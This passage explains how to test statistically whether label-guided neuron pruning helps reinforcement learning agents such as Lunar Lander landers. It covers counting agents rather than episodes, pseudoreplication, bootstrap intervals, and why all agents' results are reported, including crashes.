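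Even with the quick attack, the random sets alone require 200 × 100 × 3 × 20, or 1.2 million, episodes before retraining. At 300 steps per episode and 2,000 steps per second, this would take 50 hours on one processor core. That's practical for Lunar Lander, but not for many robots.

### Why agents count and episodes don't

The rank test on a single agent shows whether the labels helped with that agent, which may be all an engineer needs to know before deploying it. Running 10,000 episodes instead of 100 would measure the agent's return more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether labels would help with the next agent, which will have different neurons.

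Biologists face the same problem with laboratory animals. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives the example of taking two blood samples from each rat, which doubles the number of samples but not the number of rats. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* warns that treating such measurements as independent inflates the sample size and produces more false positives. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) found this mistake in 46% of a sample of animal studies.

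Patterson and colleagues compare a trained agent to an individual rat and the training algorithm to its subspecies. By this analogy, episodes from one agent are repeated measurements of one individual, and so are copies of that agent with different neurons removed, because they all inherited the same weights. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) follow the same principle in the main experiment of *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, where they average the return over 100 episodes to get a single score for each training run.

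For the Lunar Lander test, this means calculating one number per agent, such as the return of the label-guided copy minus the median return of the random copies. If the labels are useless, each number is about equally likely to be positive or negative, and the chance that at least 15 of 20 are positive is about 2%. Picking out the agent with the strongest result would be misleading, because even with useless labels, at least one of the 20 agents would have a rank-test p-value below 0.05 about 64% of the time.

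Agarwal and colleagues advise against using 0.05 as a pass mark, because a p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect, and one above 0.05 doesn't prove there is no effect. They recommend reporting the size of the improvement with a confidence interval. One way to get the interval is the bootstrap, in which the experimenter repeatedly draws 20 results at random from the 20 agents, allowing repeats, and measures how much the average varies.

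Twenty agents is a reasonable minimum, but it doesn't guarantee a reliable comparison. Patterson and colleagues consider five runs insufficient for strong claims in almost all cases. In one simple task, about 5% of their DQN agents did extremely badly, and a sample of ten agents would include none of these about 60% of the time. Around 20 runs gave accurate bootstrap intervals, and 30 gave a good estimate of the average. *AdaStop* (2023) avoids fixing the number beforehand by training agents in batches and testing after each batch, so clear differences take fewer runs to detect. Its thresholds account for the repeated testing.

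More recent results confirm that results from a few agents can be very unrepresentative. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained 100 agents with PPO and 100 with SAC on each of 59 simulated control tasks. The returns were compatible with a bell curve in only about a third of cases. On one pendulum swing-up task, 30% of the PPO agents failed, and the usual range of one standard deviation around the average excluded them. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

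Agarwal and colleagues recommend averaging scores with the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarter. It gives steadier comparisons from few runs, but with 20 agents it would ignore the five worst. Patterson and colleagues object to discarding such agents, since some of their DQN landers flew off and collected enormous penalties until the episode ended. If label-guided pruning worked well on 17 landers and made three crash, the interquartile mean wouldn't show the crashes, so the experimenter should report every agent's result.
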